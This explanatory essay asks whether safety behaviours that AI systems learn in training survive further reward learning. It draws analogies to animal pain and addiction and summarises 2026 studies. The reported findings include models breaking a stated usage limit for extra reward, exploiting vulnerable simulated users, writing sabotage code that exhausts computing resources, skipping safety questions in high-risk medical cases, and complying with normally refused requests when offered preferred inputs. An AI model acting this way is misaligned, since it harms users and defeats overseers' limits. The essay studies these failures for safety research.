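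Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human aims because they lack the elaborate set of opposing drives that humans have. Developers usually train a large model first and then adjust it with a reward based on people's judgements of its answers. But having such drives doesn't guarantee safety. The same paper describes addictive drugs and processed sugar as hijacking them.

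Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. Genes can connect an inherited reaction to signals from the eyes or skin, because these arrive at predictable places in the brain. But each person has to learn the concept of death, and genes can't specify which brain cells will represent it. People blind from birth, for example, develop a very different layout of brain functions. Turner put the chance that genes directly detect several thoughts of this kind at about 3%.

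If he is right, people inherit pain but have to learn that their brains are worth protecting. Engineers face the same limit. They can connect a penalty to a temperature sensor before training begins, but they can't connect one to the agent's concept of its own hardware, because they don't know where in the network that concept will form, if it forms at all.

One critic replied to Turner that evolution had built systems for regulating the body long before large brains existed. Genes could tie goals to signals from these systems, such as hunger, and leave the brain to learn what satisfies them. Another critic suggested that a crude inherited detector could pick out a learned concept early in life, and that the concept could then replace the detector. Imprinting seems to work this way when a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees. As this account predicts, the duckling can end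 up following something other than its mother.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed *shard theory*, which holds that people learn most of their values through fairly simple inherited rewards. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise the theory, and objects that the theory implies genes shape the brain mostly before birth. A commenter replied that inherited rewards can themselves change with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty. Evidence that values are partly heritable would not disprove the theory either, because genes could affect people's values just by making some rewards stronger, much as strains of rats differ in how much shock they will accept for food.

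Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. On this view, a protection that an AI system gets from training is more like a person's learned fear of stoves than like pain. But developers can copy a trained system exactly, including everything it has learned about protecting itself, which no one can do with a person.

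### From inherited to trained protection

The human and animal cases suggest a pessimistic argument about artificial agents:

1. Animals inherit protections, such as pain and hunger, that they can't simply switch off.
2. Reward can nevertheless lead them to act against these protections.
3. Knowing about the harm doesn't reliably stop them.
4. An artificial agent's protections come only from training, so they are easier to override.
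5. The agent goes on learning from reward after it has acquired them.
6. Reward will therefore override the agent's protections sooner than it overrides an animal's.

Animals inherit protections of the body, although many of these need experience to develop properly, as Melzack's isolated dogs showed. Reward can override them, but the clearest cases involve severe distress, or drugs or electrical currents that act directly on the reward system. Even then, most people who try cocaine don't become dependent on it, and most animals cut back on drugs when shocks begin. The evidence therefore shows that an override is possible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

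An artificial agent might have easier access to its own reward than people do. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers connecting an agent's reward to a physical button and compares the button to an addictive drug. He thinks many people avoid such drugs because their other drives compete with the attraction. The plan he discusses would remove an agent's other drives, leaving it rather like a rat alone in a bare cage with one lever.

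Such an agent might protect its hardware, because it needs a working computer to get more reward. Suppose it can expect a reward of 1 at every step. If each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, all its future reward is worth 100, and it should not wreck its computer for a single reward of 10. If each step's delay halves the value, its future reward is worth only 2, and it should wreck the computer to get the 10. This assumes the agent knows that wrecking the computer would end its rewards, whereas the rats that starved beside a stimulation lever probably did not know they were dying.

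People with an addiction often know the harm and continue anyway, so knowledge does not reliably protect them. But it does help. Many veterans stayed off heroin partly because they feared for their health, and people chose drugs less often after seeing health warnings.

The claim that trained protections are easier to override is the weakest step in the argument. A trained protection can be strong, since engineers could train an agent with a penalty for damage far larger than any reward it is likely to meet. It matters more whether the penalty continues after training. A person feels pain every time they touch a hot pan, but an artificial agent may get no further penalty for damage once its training is over.

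Suppose an agent has learned in training to expect a penalty of 2 for overheating its processor, and the penalty then stops. If the agent lowers the penalty it expects by 10% each time it overheats the processor without being penalized, the expected penalty falls below 1 after seven times, and a reward of 1 is then enough to make overheating seem worthwhile. But an agent that still expects a penalty of 2 has no reason to overheat its processor for a reward of 1, so it may never discover that the penalty has stopped. A trained protection could therefore last a long time if nothing leads the agent to test it.

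The agent may not go on learning from reward after its release. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network, known as its weights, and developers often freeze these before they release a system. Reward can't change frozen weights, so the agent could not gradually learn to override a protection unless its developers trained it again. An animal can learn this way, as when a drug gains value over hundreds of doses. The agent might still damage its hardware if training had already left it with a stronger motive to damage it than to protect it, or if new information changed its plans.

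## Do protections learned in training survive further reward learning?

A language model's behaviour can change in two ways. Further training adjusts its weights, which affects every later conversation. A model with frozen weights may also behave differently as a conversation goes on, because each reply depends on the text so far, but this change doesn't carry over to a new conversation. The pessimistic argument about trained protections concerns changes to the weights. Experiments from 2026 give it some support, but they also show that whether protections survive depends heavily on what the later training rewards.

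### A clinical agent that asked fewer questions

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model, MedGemma-4B, on simulated patients. In one task, the model had to decide whether to renew a prescription, and it could first ask about things like kidney function or side effects, one at a time. After initial training to imitate 800 example dialogues, it asked an average of 2.8 questions per case.

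They then trained it with reward, using the score

value of the final decision − 0.03 × number of questions

After this training, the model asked only 1.3 questions per case. A second version, also rewarded for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient, asked 1.6. The average score over 60 test cases rose from 0.318 to 0.431 in the first version and 0.415 in the second. But in the seven high-risk cases, it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 in the first version and 0.043 in the second. Both scores are well below the 0.151 the model scored before any of this training.

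The average could rise because only seven of the 60 cases were high-risk patients. Asking 1.5 fewer questions added about 0.045 per case, while the fall of 0.163 in the high-risk cases lowered the average by only about 0.019.

The clinical model had no equivalent of the pain that Olds's rats still felt on the electrified grid. Its cautious questioning depended on the same weights that the reward training adjusted, so the training could weaken the protection itself. In every high-risk case, at least one of 12 attempts still scored nearly as well as the best possible procedure, but Murphy and Saenz attribute this to repeated sampling rather than careful questioning.

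This experiment was small, with one training run for each version. The reward also penalised the model for every question, so the later training directly discouraged the protected behaviour. A reward without that penalty might have weakened the protection more slowly or not at all.

Rewarding useful questions helped more in another task, choosing a dose of blood thinner. The model initially asked about 2.8 questions per case, which was also the ideal number. Ordinary reward training cut this to 1.4. Adding a moderate bonus for informative questions kept it at 2.7, but doubling the bonus raised it to 4.1, which was too many. Developers can apparently use reward to maintain a protective habit, but they have to find the right amount for each task.

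### When safety training holds

A trained protection could last longer if it keeps the agent from trying the harmful behaviour at all, as in the example of the overheating processor. In the most common form of reward training for language models, the model learns only from its own responses. If it hardly ever gives a harmful response, the reward can rarely reinforce one.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models talked to simulated users and were rewarded for satisfying them. Half of the users preferred replies that were bad for them, such as encouragement to take up smoking. A model could also please these users safely, for instance by asking questions. The researchers measured exploitation as how much more harmful a model's replies to these users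 were than its replies to the others.

In the role of a therapist, larger models exploited users much less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. The researchers then trained two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been through chat and safety training. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models, so size alone does not explain why the larger chat models exploited users less. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which may have helped it act like a responsible therapist.

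In two other environments, larger models exploited users more. Model size correlated with exploitation at 0.81 for a general chatbot giving advice about risky behaviour and at 0.72 for one answering political questions. When the researchers told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, the correlation largely disappeared. It came close to reversing when they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear sign that caution is needed, but they are also better at inferring from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

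The researchers made the comparison with untrained models only in the therapy environment, so it is unclear whether safety training gave weaker protection in the other two environments or none at all.

A protection can also hold for a while and then fail. In the therapy environment, exploitation by a model with 4 billion parameters did not increase during the first half of training, but then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest models of the same family. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also started at zero exploitation but stayed much safer. Early behaviour did not predict which models would resist, as with the Geneva mice before their first shocks.

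### Making a protection harder to forget

Even harmless training can damage an earlier protection. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may refuse fewer of them after training on school mathematics, because the new training changes weights that the refusals depended on. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent this by changing the original safety training.

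Ordinary reward training maximises the average reward. Their method asks how far the average could fall if later training moved the model a limited distance in the worst possible direction. This leads to a different quantity to maximise:

−λ × log(average of *e*^(−*r*/λ))

Here *r* is the reward for a response, and a smaller λ makes bad responses count more heavily. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9. But with λ at 0.2, the formula gives the first model 0.8 and the second only about 0.45. The second model scores lower because later training could easily make its occasional bad responses more common.

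The researchers gave two models, Mistral and Qwen, safety training by either the ordinary method or the new one, then trained them further on mathematics problems. The models trained by the new method still refused more of the harmful requests than those trained by the ordinary method. The two versions of Mistral solved 56.2% and 55.5% of the problems afterwards, so the one trained by the new method had not simply learned less from the later training.

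The method also preserved an ability unrelated to safety. Models that could solve about 73% of a set of harder mathematics problems were then trained to write code. With ordinary training, their mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while with the best version of the new method it fell to 64.5%. Coding scores were almost identical under both methods.

In most of this later training, the models imitated example answers. When Sabbaghi and colleagues instead rewarded models for being helpful, all the models became less safe. The new method reduced this loss of safety but made answers slightly less helpful.

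The models also kept more of their safety when the researchers mixed safety examples, equal to 5% of the original set, into the mathematics training. Like the aversion that the self-injury app trained, a model's learned protection seems to need continued practice.

### Penalising violations during training

If developers know which behaviour they want to prevent, they can keep penalising it while they train the model to do useful work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted approach. In one task, the model had to complete jobs using an outside service that it was permitted to use only a limited number of times, but the software did not enforce the limit.

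Let *C* be the highest reward the model can earn within the rules and *S* the highest it can earn by breaking them. A penalty *P* for any violation makes obeying the better choice if

*P* > *S* − *C*

If *C* is 0.7 and *S* is 0.9, any penalty above 0.2 is enough, and Shen used 1. The reward for a violation had a limit in these tasks, unlike the value of a drug in Redish's model, so a fixed penalty could always exceed it.

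The results for the task with the outside service come from 48 attempts by each version of the model under each level of permission:

| | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward for work, penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

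The model trained with the penalty did less work under the tight limit than the model trained without it, as you would expect if much of the second model's extra work came from unauthorised use of the service. But when the first model had wider permission, it used the service more and did nearly as much work as the second. It had apparently learned to stay within the limit rather than to avoid the service altogether.

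Training with the penalty also helped the model follow unfamiliar rules. In 32 new tasks, the requirements for releasing a piece of work changed while the model was working on it. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone.

Violations were easier to prevent than to eliminate once the model had learned them. When Shen added the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules, violations became less common but did not disappear. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model eventually committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts at the task with the outside service.

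These results are evidence against the claim that trained protections are inherently easy to override, at least while the penalty continues. They don't show how long the protection would last if training continued without the penalty.

### Gambling within a conversation

Models can also become more reckless without any change to their weights. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six language models play a simulated slot machine, each starting with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a player lost 10% of each bet on average and the best choice was not to play. The models could stop at any time.

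When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the model could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%.

To test whether larger bets were the explanation, the researchers ran another experiment with three of the models. In some games the model had to bet the maximum every time, and in others it could bet any amount up to the same maximum. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

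The freedom to change the bet after a loss seems to matter most. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, in 5% when it picked a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake of up to $70 each round. Raising the limit to the whole $100 made little further difference.

Part of this gap comes from how long the model played. It usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose the stake, and playing a losing game for longer makes going broke more likely. In a similar comparison, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games when the stake was fixed, and another model, Gemma, in only 21.

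Asking the models to set their own profit target also made them more reckless. In a second game, where they chose between investments that all lost money on average, it raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their final balance had no such effect. The models raised their target during play in nearly half of the games, so it was not a reliable stopping point.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the pattern of choices, and don't claim that the models felt craving. The models had no bodies to protect, and they lost only imaginary money, much as the people in the pirate study lost only points. Telling the models to maximise their expected winnings narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting.

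### Inputs that models prefer

A closer parallel to brain self-stimulation would be an input that a model chooses over almost anything else. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes such inputs, called *euphorics*. The researchers make them by repeatedly asking a model which of two things it prefers and adjusting a text or image until the model chooses it as often as possible.

One euphoric text, made for a version of Qwen, describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and the company of loved ones. The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiling families or a Buddha in a garden. The Center for AI Safety reports that, in contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

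The researchers also report behaviour that resembles addiction. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), models chose repeatedly between several options, one of which delivered a euphoric, and came to choose that option most of the time. When promised more of the euphoric, they also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Their behaviour appears to have changed within a session, without a change to their weights.

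The preference is unsurprising, because the researchers had searched for inputs that the models would choose. Euphorics also made models describe themselves as happier, which is more informative because the search had not rewarded this directly. Choosing between descriptions is still very different from giving up a meal, because when a model picks a pleasant afternoon over a stranger's life in a hypothetical question, nobody dies and the model loses nothing.

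### Is a preferred input pleasant?

The Center for AI Safety says that models behave as though they have wellbeing, but that they aren't necessarily conscious. In *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams examines the evidence. He asks whether models' internal states function as pleasure and displeasure do in animals, not whether models are conscious. He argues that the experiments can't yet distinguish such states from several simpler possibilities.

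A model may have preferences without enjoying anything, which in Berridge's terms would be wanting without liking. It may judge that something is good without enjoying it, as a chess player can calmly judge that a position is winning. Or it may be playing the part of a happy or unhappy assistant without feeling either emotion.

These possibilities are hard to exclude because of how the researchers questioned the models. They gave each model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The answers were fairly consistent, and across 42 models they correlated at 0.47 with separate ratings of happiness. But a model that had learned how people usually feel about such conversations could also answer consistently.

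Williams is more persuaded by a test in which models could end a conversation. The models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation they had rated as worse, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might also end an abusive conversation because it judged the exchange inappropriate. The researchers did not test whether altering the internal state they had identified would make a model end the conversation.

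Pleasure should also make an agent seek more of what causes it. Williams writes that the researchers did not test this, but Fortune describes repeated choices that seem to be such a test. Still, repeatedly picking an option shows that the model prefers it, but does not show that the model is pursuing a pleasant state. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller to change how they feel, and Williams found no comparable behaviour in the main studies he reviewed.

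*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measuring such states and proposes three tests. First, different measures of the state should agree. Second, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Third, if researchers have trained a model to shift its state, that state should still differ from the original model's when both models receive the same conversation history. The third test would help distinguish a lasting change in the weights from a mood suggested by the conversation.

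### Damage to the machine itself

There is very little direct evidence about whether agents protect the machines they run on. Experiments on trained protections mostly concern rules of conduct, such as asking a patient enough questions or staying within a limit. An agent could follow these rules and still be careless with its hardware, or the reverse.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, gives an early example of self-inflicted damage. In one of its simple simulated worlds, an agent can drink whisky that randomises its later actions. This impairs the agent's control over its behaviour but does not damage the computer running the simulation.

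Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a risk to real computing resources in *The Missing Half*. They trained eight models to solve programming problems and ran the code the models wrote. They also told the models things that might motivate sabotage, such as that the developers might abandon them if results were poor. They then used automated checks to look for harmful code, including code that overloaded processors, filled disks or used up memory.

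In nine scenarios about computing resources, the models received only background information and no hint that they should do any of this. Llama-3.1-8B still produced such code in 81.5% of training runs, compared with 11.1% for two models that reason at length before answering. A run counted if it contained even one instance, so the behaviour may have been rare even in Llama's runs.

This is weak evidence about self-protection. Filling a disk or overloading a processor usually stops work for a while without destroying anything. The computer that ran the code was not necessarily the one running the model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models could tell the difference. No one had first trained the models to protect the hardware, so the reward had no such protection to override.

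Researchers could test this more directly with a cheap, replaceable processor. They would train an agent with a penalty for overheating the processor, then remove the penalty and reward work that goes faster when the processor runs too hot. If the agent ran on that processor and had enough evidence to work out that it did, the experiment would also test Hutter's expectation that it would learn to look after its own hardware.
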